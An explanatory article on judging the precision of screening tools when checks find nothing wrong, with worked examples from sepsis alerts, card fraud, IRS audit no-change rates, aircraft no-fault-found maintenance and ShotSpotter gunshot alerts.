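# Measuring the precision of screening tools when verifications find no problem

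## Flags, checks and what they reveal about a screening tool

A screening tool is a test, set of rules or statistical model that goes through a large number of cases and flags the few that deserve a closer look. Hospitals use such tools to find patients who are developing sepsis (organ dysfunction caused by infection), and card companies use them to find fraudulent payments. The closer look is called a verification, and might be a medical work-up or a call to the cardholder. Its result is confirmed if it finds the problem and null if it doesn't.

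False alarms tend to far outnumber correct flags. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis tool made by Epic Systems across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At the alert threshold they studied, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not meet the criteria for sepsis.

An organisation that runs a screening tool can't easily judge the tool's quality from the outcomes of its checks, because a check that finds no problem doesn't necessarily mean the flag was wrong. The check may have missed a real problem, or someone may have ordered it for a reason unrelated to the flag.

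### From score to recorded outcome

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described how a card payment moves through a detection system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, and blocking rules refuse payments that are plainly fraudulent. The main screening begins only after a payment has passed both stages and gone through. The system adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase. Rules written by investigators then produce one score, and a classifier trained on earlier payments produces another, which is its estimate of the probability of fraud.

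A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' formal model, the threshold depends on capacity. If investigators can check *k* payments a day, the *k* riskiest payments that day raise flags, so the same score can raise a flag on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The sepsis tool instead gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score is above a fixed cut-off. For their analysis, Wong and colleagues set each health system's cut-off at the score where the tool would catch 60% of sepsis cases. This was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score of 20 would be flagged in Michigan but not at Emory.

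To verify the flag, an investigator next opens the payment in a case-management tool, which also displays the payment's score. The investigator then calls the cardholder and labels the payment "genuine" or "fraudulent". This label helps to train the next version of the classifier. An investigator who finds fraud typically also checks the card's other recent payments, so some payments are labelled without ever having been flagged.

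Investigators never see most payments. These payments stay unlabelled unless a cardholder disputes them, and after enough days without a dispute, the system records them as genuine by default. The "genuine" label therefore covers payments that a cardholder confirmed by phone, payments that nobody checked, and some frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed.

Evaluators also have to define a case before they count anything. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates the same Epic model in two ways. When each hospital stay counted as one case, 14.5% of the flags were right at a cut-off of 25. When each score counted as a case, the share fell to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who answers every alert, while the higher one describes results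 per patient. In the example below, each case counts once and raises at most one flag.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a tool screens 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 have a problem. The tool flags 5,000 cases, and 600 of those have the problem. Setting the flag against the true state gives four cells:

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
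| Not flagged | 400 | 94,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The usual measures of a screening tool are ratios between these cells and totals.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | real problems ÷ all cases | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1% |
| Recall | flagged real problems ÷ all real problems | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| Precision | flagged real problems ÷ all flags | 600 ÷ 5,000 = 12% |
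| False positive rate | false flags ÷ all cases without a problem | 4,400 ÷ 99,000 = 4.4% |

Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They also use specificity, the share of sound cases that the tool does not flag, which equals 100% minus the false positive rate.

Recall and precision have the same numerator, and people often mistake one for the other. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes much of the confusion to definitions that do not make clear which group the proportion is taken from. Recall is the proportion of cases known to have the problem that the tool flagged, while precision is the proportion of flagged cases that have the problem. Treating them as interchangeable is like reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. The two differ widely in some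 of the published tests Trevethan collected. One test for shoulder pain had a sensitivity (recall) of 96% and a positive predictive value (precision) of 15%, while for a test for peripheral artery disease the figures were 45% and 100%.

The false positive rate can also be mistaken for the share of flags that are false. In the example, 88% of the flags are false, but the false positive rate is only 4.4% because it is a share of all 99,000 sound cases, most of which were not flagged.

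These invented numbers are not far from real ones. Wong and colleagues studied four groups of patients, the largest at MetroHealth in Cleveland. After exclusions, sepsis prevalence there was 1.8% across about 104,000 encounters. With the cut-off set for 60% recall, the tool had a false positive rate of 4% and a precision of 20%.

### What an organisation observes

In practice, nobody knows the true column totals. An organisation knows that it screened 100,000 cases and that the tool flagged 5,000, but it learns more about a case only by verifying it or waiting for a problem to surface. Even verification gives only the verifier's verdict, which may be wrong. Medical researchers used to call the definitive check a "gold standard", but Trevethan notes that they increasingly prefer "reference standard" because the supposedly definitive checks have also raised doubts.

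Let the organisation verify all 5,000 flags and nothing else. Its verifier finds 80% of the real problems it examines (the verifier sensitivity) and never confirms a problem that is not there (a verifier specificity of 100%). Of the 600 real problems among the flags, the verifier confirms 480 and misses 120. It also clears all 4,400 false flags. The record then looks like this:

| | Confirmed result | Null result | Not verified | Total |
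|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 4,520 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 0 | 95,000 | 95,000 |

The 4,520 null results consist of 4,400 false flags and 120 missed problems, and the record does not show which are which. A careful organisation might label a null result inconclusive when the check could not establish whether there was a problem, perhaps because the cardholder never answered the telephone. This does not help much with the 120 missed problems, since a verifier who has overlooked something usually files an ordinary null result.

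Verification confirmed 480 of the 5,000 flags checked, so the tool's apparent precision is 9.6%, while its true precision is 12%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) likewise uses "apparent" for accuracy figures based on a reference that itself contains errors.

A verifier sensitivity of 80% may well be an overestimate. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in clinical notes drafted by AI, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer flagged every faulty note and no others, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes. If it raised false alarms, they may have caught a larger share. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

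Mathematical work on auditing often sets this difficulty aside. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) study a stream of AI decisions of which an expert reviews only some. They set *e* to 1 if a decision is wrong and 0 if it is not, and *H* to 1 if the decision is audited and 0 if it is not, so *e* is visible only when *H* = 1. They also assume that the auditor corrects every error it is shown. Screening programmes, too, can see whether a decision was wrong only in the cases they check, but few can count on an auditor who corrects every error.

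The lower row of the record holds no outcomes. Arifin and Yusof (2022) use the same layout in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, with a column for unverified cases beside the verdicts. In their worked example, 2,688 patients had a heart scan, but only 471 had the invasive examination that determines whether they have coronary artery disease. The true state of the other 2,217 (82.5%) is unknown. Statisticians call this partial verification when the choice of whom to check depends on the flag or on other signs of a problem.

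Checking only flagged records is common practice, according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), and it yields evidence only about precision. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a human coder audited a classifier's labels for exchanges between users and AI assistants, and the paper states that such audits "do not identify recall". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It measures the recall of each run of its system as the share of 59 expert-confirmed errors that the run flags. But the experts audited only questions that the system had flagged somewhere, so the 59 exclude any error that the system never flagged.

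Another way to measure recall is to use cases whose true state is already known. *To Err Is Human* (2025) does this for an AI checker of published papers. People reviewed 316 issues the checker flagged in 60 papers, which gave the precision estimate and filled in the upper row of the two-by-two table. To estimate recall, the researchers planted mistakes in several papers and counted how many the checker caught. The recall estimate applies to planted mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than those authors make unintentionally.

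Wong and colleagues could report recall without planting any cases because they applied the same sepsis criteria to every encounter in the analysis, flagged or not. But those criteria depend on what clinicians did. They count an infection as suspected only if the patient had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected could be counted as not having it.

If problems are rare, the false positive rate is the measure in the table least affected by a blank lower row. If the organisation in the example treats every case without a confirmed problem as sound, it divides 4,520 by 99,520 and gets 4.5%, close to the true 4.4%. Recall can be far off even when problems are rare, because the record of checks would look the same whether the 95,000 unflagged cases contained 400 problems or 4,000.

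### Three questions about the record

In the example, the verifier missed a real problem in 120 of the 4,520 null results. That is fewer than 3% of the null results, but a fifth of all the real problems that the tool flagged. The organisation sees only the total number of null results, and cannot work out how many of them are misses without some independent idea of how good its verifier is.

Here the unchecked cases contain 400 problems out of 1,000. Machine learning researchers use the term selective labels when outcomes are available only for cases that an earlier decision singled out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as evaluation data that come from the decision system one hopes to improve. The cases singled out can differ sharply from the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target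 Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained models on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation. The models ranked risk well among such patients but worse than chance among untested ones. The two results are not fully comparable, because the untested patients had no catheterisation result and the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days instead.

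In the example a flag triggered every verification, but a complaint, a routine schedule or a doctor's suspicion can also trigger one. In the data of Schubert and colleagues, doctors could act on symptoms and blood tests that the electrocardiogram models never received. If a tool flags a case in the morning, a customer complains about it in the afternoon and an investigator then confirms the problem, the flag was correct, but the complaint might have led to the discovery anyway. If a scheduled inspection of an unflagged case finds nothing, the tool made no error, although an analyst whose database stores only outcomes may count the result as one.

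## Why most verifications find nothing wrong

In the example, 4,520 of the 5,000 checks find nothing, although the tool flags 60% of the cases with a real problem and only 4.4% of the sound ones. This happens because there are 99 sound cases for every case with a problem, so even at the lower rate the tool flags far more sound cases than problem cases.

### How prevalence limits precision

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the exact relation. Write π for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Among *N* cases, π*N* have a problem, and the tool flags a share *r* of them, which makes π*rN* correct flags. The other (1 − π)*N* cases are sound, and the tool flags a share *f* of those, which makes (1 − π)*fN* false flags. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision, and *N* cancels out:

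precision = π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

In the example, π*r* is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and (1 − π)*f* is 0.99 × 0.0444 = 0.044, so precision is 0.006 ÷ 0.05, or 12%.

Suppose the same tool screens another 100,000 cases, of which only 100 have a problem. Prevalence is now 0.1% instead of 1%, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The tool flags 60 of the 100 real problems and 4,440 of the 99,900 sound cases, so its precision falls to 60 ÷ 4,500, or about 1.3%. The number of checks hardly changes, because most of the flags were already false at the higher prevalence.

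| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| 1% | 600 | 4,400 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 4,440 | 1.3% |

The relation is simpler in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a case in the original example has a problem are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by *r* ÷ *f*, which is 13.5 for this tool, giving odds of 13.5 to 99, or a probability of 12%. For half of its flags to be right at 1% prevalence, a tool has to multiply the odds by 99, so a tool with 60% recall could flag no more than about 0.6% of the sound cases. At 0.1% prevalence, the limit is about 0.06%.

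The formula also comes close to the MetroHealth results in the 2026 multicentre study of Epic's updated sepsis tool. With MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, recall of 60% and false positive rate of 4%, the formula gives a precision of about 22%. The reported precision was 20%, and rounding in the inputs could account for the difference.

The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes, but populations with different prevalence usually differ in other ways too. A hospital with fewer septic patients may also see milder cases, which a tool could catch less often. Precision would then be lower than the formula predicts from prevalence alone.

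### When a check is worth making

An organisation can reduce its null results by raising the threshold for a flag, but whether it should do so depends on the cost of a check and the value of finding a problem. Suppose a check costs 200 and finding a problem is worth 5,000. If a case has a problem with probability *p* and the check never misses one, the expected gain from checking is 5,000*p* − 200, which is positive when *p* is above 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. At 4%, the organisation breaks even on average, although 24 out of 25 checks find nothing.

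The verifier in the example misses a fifth of real problems, so the expected gain from a check is only 4,000*p* − 200, and the break-even probability rises to 5%. At that probability, 4% of checks confirm a problem.

Verifying all 5,000 flags costs 1,000,000 and produces 480 finds worth 2,400,000. The organisation gains 1,400,000 even though more than 90% of its checks find nothing wrong. If prevalence were 0.1%, verifying all 4,500 flags would cost 900,000 and produce 48 finds worth 240,000, a loss of 660,000.

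These totals average over all flags, but the break-even rule applies to each one. Suppose the 1,000 flags with the highest scores contain 360 of the real problems and the other 4,000 contain 240. The lower group then has a precision of 6%. Checking it costs 800,000 and produces 192 finds worth 960,000, for a gain of 160,000. If a manager drops the lower group because so many of its checks find nothing, apparent precision triples from 9.6% to 28.8%, but the organisation loses that gain and misses the 192 problems. The opposite mistake is to keep checking a group that loses money because the programme as a whole makes a profit. This could happen if the lower group contained only 120 real problems, a precision of 3%.

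Checks also burden the person or business under investigation. If each check of a sound case causes them time and worry valued at 300, and checks never miss a problem, the break-even probability rises from 4% to about 9.4%. The lower group, at 6%, would no longer be worth checking. An organisation that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to check too many cases.

Limited staff push in the other direction, since each check takes time that could go to a better one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, ran into this limit in 2024. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy for Examining Large* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the agency, describes a campaign in which the IRS had written to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. Of these, 163 never replied, and the IRS rejected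 replies from another 182 for reasons such as insufficient evidence. It audited none of them as part of the campaign, because it wanted its staff for higher-priority work and too little time remained before the legal deadline. Some of the skipped audits may well have been worth their cost.

### How earlier checks lower the yield of later ones

A confirmed result usually leads to a repair, so the next round of screening starts with fewer problems. Suppose the organisation in the example repairs the 480 problems it confirmed and screens the same 100,000 cases a year later, with no new problems in the meantime. Of the 520 problems left, the tool flagged 120 the first time, but the verifier missed them. The tool did not flag the other 400. If the tool flags the same 5,000 cases again, its precision is 120 ÷ 5,000, or 2.4%. If the repairs also removed whatever had raised the flags, the tool flags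 4,520 cases and its precision is about 2.7%.

Precision has fallen by around four-fifths without any change to the tool. Recall has also fallen, from 60% to 23%, because the repairs removed only problems that the tool could detect. A Bayes calculation that assumed fixed recall would have given a precision of about 6.6% at the new prevalence of 0.52%, which is much too high.

Checks can also lower prevalence among people who are never checked, if the risk of a check persuades them to follow the rules. Under IRS policy, the primary objective in selecting returns for audit is to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The report quotes a 2002 paper in which Alan Plumley found "strong evidence" that audits have this effect, though he called the results preliminary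 in the title.

A growing share of null results can therefore mean either that a programme is working or that the tool has become worse. This matters for one of TIGTA's suggested improvements, which is to stop a model from recommending an audit issue that consistently leads to no adjustment. If taxpayers report an item correctly only because they expect the IRS to check it, ending the checks could bring the errors back.

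### No-change rates in US tax audits

The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* gives the number of audits that ended without any adjustment, which the IRS calls "no change", by type of return. The table below uses tax year 2021, the most recent year outside the normal three-year limit for audits. The no-change rate is the number of no-change audits divided by the number of closed audits. The last column divides by all audits, including those still open, to show how low the rate would be if every open audit ended in a change.

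| Type of return | Closed audits | No change | No-change rate | If all open audits end in a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment tax | 25,097 | 1,792 | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Individual income tax | 498,386 | 65,979 | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Corporation income tax | 4,929 | 1,830 | 37.1% | 29.3% |
| S corporation (profits pass to shareholders) | 5,663 | 2,745 | 48.5% | 42.2% |
| Partnership | 3,845 | 3,405 | 88.6% | 64.9% |

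Verifications can find problems more often than not. Around 87% of closed IRS audits of individuals led to a change. This may be because errors are common among the returns the IRS considers, or because its selection methods are good at finding them, but we can't tell which from the rate alone.

The no-change rate also doesn't measure any one screening tool, because the IRS chooses returns in several ways, including computerised screening and random sampling. In the division that handles small businesses and self-employed people, only about 29% of the field audits closed in fiscal year 2023 came from the agency's main scoring formula, according to TIGTA.

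The no-change rate for partnership audits depends heavily on whether the denominator includes open audits. TIGTA reports that the rate rose only slightly, from 44% for tax year 2014 to 47% for tax year 2021, but those percentages match the counts in the 2024 edition of the Data Book only if open audits are included. In that edition, the IRS had closed 2,677 audits of partnership returns for 2021, 2,456 of them with no change, and still had 2,513 open. Dividing by closed audits alone gives 92%, about double the 45% for 2014. The 92% is probably an overestimate, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, while the 47% counts every open audit as having found a problem. A year later, when more of the audits had closed, the no-change rate was 89% of closed audits and 65% of all audits.

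The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, avoided much of this difficulty by studying older returns. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) covers partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners. For tax years 2010 to 2018, almost 81% of closed field audits of these partnerships ended in no change, more than double the rate for large corporations.

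The comparison with corporations is imperfect because "no change" means something different for each. A partnership generally pays no income tax itself and passes its profits and losses to its partners. GAO therefore counted a partnership audit as no change if it did not alter the reported income, losses, deductions or credits. A corporate audit counted as no change if the tax bill stayed the same. IRS officials told GAO they were considering another rate for large partnerships that would take account of the whole ownership structure.

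Audit changes sometimes favor the taxpayer. In fiscal year 2025, 16,158 audits led to refunds. When audits of large partnerships led to a change, the average adjustment lowered reported income by $264,000. Some audits that count as successes in a no-change rate therefore found that the taxpayer had reported too much.

GAO offers two possible explanations for the 80% figure for large partnerships. The IRS may not be choosing the riskiest returns, or it may not know how to find the errors in them. Both explanations have some support. The IRS built its selection models on untested assumptions and without representative samples of returns. Errors can also be very hard to find, since more than 6,000 large partnerships had at least 20 layers of ownership by 2019.

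Deterrence is a less plausible explanation. TIGTA notes that the audit rate for partnerships with assets of at least $10 million fell from 2.7% for tax year 2011 to below 0.1% for 2023. GAO describes an internal assessment in which the IRS warned that tax advisers may see little enforcement in this area, which may have encouraged the use of partnerships to avoid tax.

A newer selection model has not yet produced a lower null rate. The IRS used a machine-learning model to analyse 282,884 partnership returns for tax year 2021, narrowed them down to 1,617 of the largest, sent 150 to human reviewers and chose 82 for audit. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them (92%) with no change. The IRS closed at least one of the other three without an audit, so the model had led to at most two adjustments. TIGTA calls the results preliminary but concludes that the IRS may need to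 refine its selection further.

Whether such a record is poor depends on how much a find is worth. GAO puts the average audit of a large partnership at 345 hours. At $200 an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, the audit costs $69,000. Audits would then break even if 6.9% of them led to a find worth $1 million in tax, or 1.4% if each find were worth $5 million. Two finds in 36 cases is a rate of 5.6%, which would be a loss at $1 million per find and a large gain at $5 million.

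The evidence on the value of these audits is mixed. TIGTA cites a 2024 study, conducted with IRS participation, which found that each dollar spent auditing complex partnerships brings in $20. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's average adjustment of minus $264,000. The two figures may cover different partnerships and years, and an adjustment to a partnership's income can raise or lower its partners' tax. If the $20 figure also holds for the newer audits, they are well worth doing despite a null rate of around 90%.

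### A model that found more tax and more null results

The IRS has also tested a new model for choosing which individual tax returns to audit. The agency's current scoring formula dates from 1969 and depends on a research programme of past audits. The new model is trained on the returns filed in the current year. A companion model, trained on the same returns, computes an expected amount for each line of a return and assigns more risk the further the reported amount is from the expected one. The selection model gives each return a single score for its total risk. For many lines, it is based on the assumption that people who break the rules report too little income or too much in expenses.

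Pilot tests indicated that the model would yield more additional tax per hour of audit work, but also a higher no-change rate. TIGTA does not give the size of either effect. When TIGTA published its report in May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

The two results are compatible because tax per hour depends on how much each successful audit finds as well as how many audits succeed. Suppose 100 audits take 1,000 hours under either method. With the old method, 80 audits find $5,000 each, which comes to $400,000, or $400 an hour. With the new method, only 50 audits find $12,000 each and the rest find nothing, which comes to $600,000, or $600 an hour. The no-change rate rises from 20% to 50%, yet the agency collects 50% more. Audits that find nothing may also be shorter, in which case a method that produces more of them would use fewer hours.

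The IRS uses the no-change rate as a key measure of how well it selects returns, and in February 2024 its commissioner told Congress that AI could reduce the number of no-change audits. The new model in the pilot made selection worse by that standard, though better when judged by revenue.

Audits of individuals show a similar conflict between lowering the no-change rate and finding more tax. In the IRS data for tax year 2021, people with total positive income (income before subtracting losses) of $10 million or more had a no-change rate of 43%, compared with 15% for those with less than $25,000. But the average closed audit led to about $175,000 in recommended additional tax in the first group and about $9,600 in the second. An agency that wanted only to reduce its no-change rate would move auditors from the richest taxpayers to some of the poorest. These figures don't show which audits are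 a better use of time, because they leave out the hours spent, and an audit of a multimillionaire probably takes much longer.

Tax per hour also has faults. It counts the tax that auditors recommend, which taxpayers may dispute. In fiscal year 2025 taxpayers disagreed with the result in only 2.5% of closed audits, but those cases accounted for $12.6 billion of the $26.8 billion in recommended tax. The measure also leaves out the burden on compliant taxpayers, which is the best reason to track the no-change rate. If the new model doubled the number of compliant people audited, a modest gain in revenue might not justify the added burden.

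A null rate is most useful for comparing two methods that screen the same population, when their flags get the same kind of check and their finds have similar value. The null rate among the lowest-scoring flags is more informative than the overall rate for setting the threshold. In the example, checking those flags is no longer worthwhile when more than 96% of the checks find no problem.

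## What a null result can mean

The null results in the example so far are 4,400 false flags and 120 real problems that the verifier missed. A check can also find nothing because the investigator arrives after the evidence has gone, asks about the wrong payment, or gives up after one unanswered call. A database with a single code for "nothing found" does not distinguish between these cases.

### Five reasons for finding nothing

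| What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| There was no problem | Another explanation for the flag, or a stronger check that also finds nothing |
| The check missed the problem | A different kind of check finds it, or the same trouble comes back |
| The problem or its evidence had gone | Recordings or logs from the time of the flag, or more confirmed results when checkers arrive sooner |
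| The check looked for something else, or found something too small to act on | The checker's notes, compared with the reason for the flag |
| The check was inconclusive or barely made | Time spent, tests run and questions left open |

Finding an innocent explanation for a flag is better evidence that the case is sound than simply finding no problem. If a cardholder says that she bought an expensive camera on holiday, the investigator knows that the payment was genuine and why it looked suspicious. An investigator who sees no sign of fraud but can't reach the cardholder knows much less.

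When a problem goes away before the check, the evaluator has to decide whether to judge the flag by conditions at the time it was raised or at the time of the check. Suppose a tool flags a restaurant because its refrigerator has failed, and the owner repairs it the day before the inspector comes. The flag was right when the tool raised it, so it should count as correct in a measure of how well the tool detects problems. The inspection still gained nothing, so in a cost calculation it belongs with the other null results.

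A check can also find no problem because its scope is too narrow. A tax auditor who examines only the income on a return won't find the inflated expenses that led the tool to flag it. A null result can also hide a small error. An auditor may find an error of $40 and close the case without a change, because correcting it would cost more than $40. Whether the tool was right then depends on how large an error it was supposed to find. An organisation that doesn't decide this before seeing the results can choose the threshold that makes the tool look more precise.

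### No fault found in aircraft maintenance

Aircraft engineers have long experience with null results, which they call "no fault found". *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual sequence. A pilot reports a malfunction, or the aircraft's built-in test raises an alarm. A technician replaces the suspect unit and sends it to a workshop. If the unit passes the workshop's tests, the workshop labels it "no fault found" and puts it back in stock.

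The name "no fault found" is in dispute. Some British engineers told Khan and colleagues they would prefer "fault not found", because "no fault found" suggests there was probably never a fault. A maker of construction vehicles disagreed, because it had tried "trouble not identified" for a while and found that the new term only confused people.

Most avionics engineers put the no-fault-found rate for any given system at 30% to 50%, according to the same review. FlightGlobal reported that in 1995 a British Airways engineer put the rate at 38% for units the airline had removed because of apparent defects, and the cost at £34 million a year. Field Service USA's *Lockheed Martin's Solution for Intermittent Fault Detection* quotes a 2019 US Defense Department memo that gives a rate of "up to 50%" for electronic components that enter maintenance.

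*What are the safety implications of no fault found?* (Pelham, 2020) reports much lower rates of 7% to 20%, depending on the method of estimation. These are shares of maintenance work orders, though, and many work orders may have nothing to do with electronic units. The rates also depend on what technicians write down. For *A research study of no fault found*, Hockley and Lacey (2017) interviewed more than 70 maintenance staff from seven Royal Air Force fleets. Some avoided the official code and wrote phrases such as "tested satis" (satisfactory) instead, which hid null results from their managers.

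Many of these null results come from real faults that appear only in flight. A cracked solder joint may lose contact when the aircraft vibrates but work perfectly on a bench. According to Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 2*, such interruptions typically last less than a few hundred nanoseconds, and traditional testers check one electrical path at a time, so a tester would have to be on the right path at the right instant to detect the break. The RAF staff similarly complained that ground tests don't reproduce the temperature, vibration and altitude of a flight. When engineers tested equipment in an environmental chamber, they found problems that normal workshop tests had missed.

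The US Air Force had this difficulty with a radar unit in its F-16 fighters. The Air Force's standard testers failed to detect the problem 51% of the time, according to Air Force slides in Anderson (2015), *The Intermittent Testing Void*. The replaceable modules inside the unit had a no-fault-found rate of 90%. Engineers eventually used a microscope and found cracked solder joints in the ribbon cable, which would explain why so many of the modules tested as sound.

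The Air Force then bought a tester that monitors all the circuits at once. It found intermittent faults in more than 60% of about 400 units. That figure alone could reflect false alarms, and Anderson works for the company that sells the tester. But the average operating time between depot repairs rose from 290 hours to 926, which is hard to explain if most of the faults were false alarms. Some of the gain may have come from a separate programme to re-solder the cables, and the slides include no comparison with units that didn't get the new test.

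Other null results come from sound units that technicians had good reason to remove. If any of three units could have caused a failure, replacing all three is often the quickest way to get the aircraft flying again. The workshop then receives one faulty unit and two sound ones, so even a perfect bench test gives a no-fault-found rate of 67%. AviationPros' *Component No Fault Found* defends the practice as prudent after a flight has diverted. The alarm in such a case is correct, although two of the three checks it leads to find nothing.

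The fault may not be on the aircraft. Aviation Today (2005) describes pilots who reported failures of ACARS, a system for sending messages between aircraft and the ground, when a ground station was out of service. The pilots had noticed a real failure, even though the workshop correctly found that the unit worked.

### What repeat removals reveal

A single null result from the workshop often doesn't settle whether a unit is faulty, but the unit's later history can help. Engineers call a unit "rogue" if it repeatedly fails in service but passes its tests. Airbus (2022) describes the pattern as a similar failure after repeated short periods of service, and warns that installing such a unit may leave a hidden fault on the aircraft. According to AviationPros' *Rogue Units*, a rogue unit is usually installed about six more times before it leaves circulation.

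Airlines and workshops therefore look for units that are removed repeatedly. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Chronic or Rogue Parts* gives three removals of the same serial number within six months as an example of a threshold. If technicians mistakenly remove each sound unit once every ten years on average, at random, the chance of three such removals in a given six months is about 1 in 50,000. An airline with 10,000 of these units would see a sound unit meet the threshold by chance about once in two and a half years, so most units that meet it probably have something wrong with them or with their surroundings.

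The surroundings matter because the calculation treats each removal as independent. If a sound unit is installed in an aircraft with damaged wiring, technicians may remove it several times for a fault that lies elsewhere. AviationPros recommends keeping a record for each serial number that includes the aircraft, position, dates and reason for removal. From this record, engineers can see whether the fault recurs when the unit is installed in other aircraft, which points to the unit, or continues in the original aircraft after the unit is replaced, which points to the wiring or another component.

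Many RAF technicians could not make this comparison. Hockley and Lacey found that staff below the rank of corporal generally had no access to fault histories, and that the tool for finding repeat faults was not available for every fleet. Technicians sometimes replaced an item even though replacing it earlier had not solved the problem, and recorded the fault as repaired. This added a false confirmed result to a maintenance record that was already missing null results.

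Repeating the same test is less informative than following the unit. Suppose the organisation in the example sends its 4,520 null results to a second verifier, who also finds 80% of real problems. If the two verifiers' misses are unrelated, the second verifier finds 96 of the 120 problems the first one missed. But if the first verifier missed them because the test can't detect them, repeating it may find none.

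Repeated flags from a screening tool can mislead in a similar way. A repeat removal usually follows a new failure in flight, so it adds evidence. But a tool that scores the same data twice will flag the same sound cases for the same reasons, so the second flag is not new evidence.

### Three precision figures from one month of gunshot alerts

Most checks of gunshot alerts in New York City neither confirm nor rule out gunfire. The alerts come from ShotSpotter, a SoundThinking system with more than 2,000 acoustic sensors in the city. Software picks out sounds that could be gunfire, and a company employee reviews them, ideally in less than a minute. If the employee classifies a sound as gunfire, the police receive an alert and can send officers to the scene.

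The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the outcomes of 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 of them as shootings. Confirmation requires evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video, a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call about a shooting. Another 47 were unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. The remaining 771 were unconfirmed, meaning officers found too little evidence to establish that anyone had fired a shot.

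The tool's precision for the month depends almost entirely on what one does with those 771 alerts.

| Treatment of the unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |
| Leave them out | 122 ÷ (122 + 47) | 72% |
| Count them as correct | (122 + 771) ÷ 940 | 95% |

If police classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, the true precision is between 13% and 95%. The figure of 72% is a guess within that range. It is correct only if shootings are as common among the 771 unconfirmed alerts as among the alerts that police could settle, which would make about 557 of the 771 real.

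That assumption holds if officers are as likely to find evidence of a shooting as of some other cause, but they may not be. A backfiring car leaves nothing on the street, so false alerts of that kind would end up in the unconfirmed group, and the 72% would be too high. If shootings are harder to prove than firecrackers, the 72% would be too low.

The range is so wide because 82% of the checks were inconclusive. Suppose that in the running example 500 of the 4,520 null results were inconclusive. Counting them as false positives gives an apparent precision of 9.6%, leaving them out gives 10.7%, and counting them as true positives gives 19.6%. The true precision of 12% lies inside this much narrower range. In other cases it could fall outside, because checks that end in an ordinary null result can also miss problems.

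June 2023 was not an unusually bad month for the system. When the auditors counted every null result as false, they found rates of 20% in July 2022, 17% in September 2022 and between 8% and 13% in the first six months of 2023.

### How an audit arrived at 97% accuracy

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. An audit it commissioned, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), reports an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when the company sent 270,367 alerts. The figure also reflects shootings that the system missed, dismissed or placed more than 25 metres from their true location. False alerts account for very little of the error, at 0.36%.

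Edgeworth took its counts of errors from SoundThinking's files. An error enters those files only if a police department reports a possible mistake and SoundThinking's own review confirms it. An alert that no department disputes counts as correct. Under this rule, New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts and 47 unfounded ones would all count as correct unless the police had disputed them.

Those 47 alerts are 5% of the month's total, about 14 times the false-alert rate that Edgeworth reports for all clients. New York may have more false alerts than other places. Police departments may also not report most of the false alerts they recognise, since an officer who finds firecrackers has little reason to complain to the vendor.

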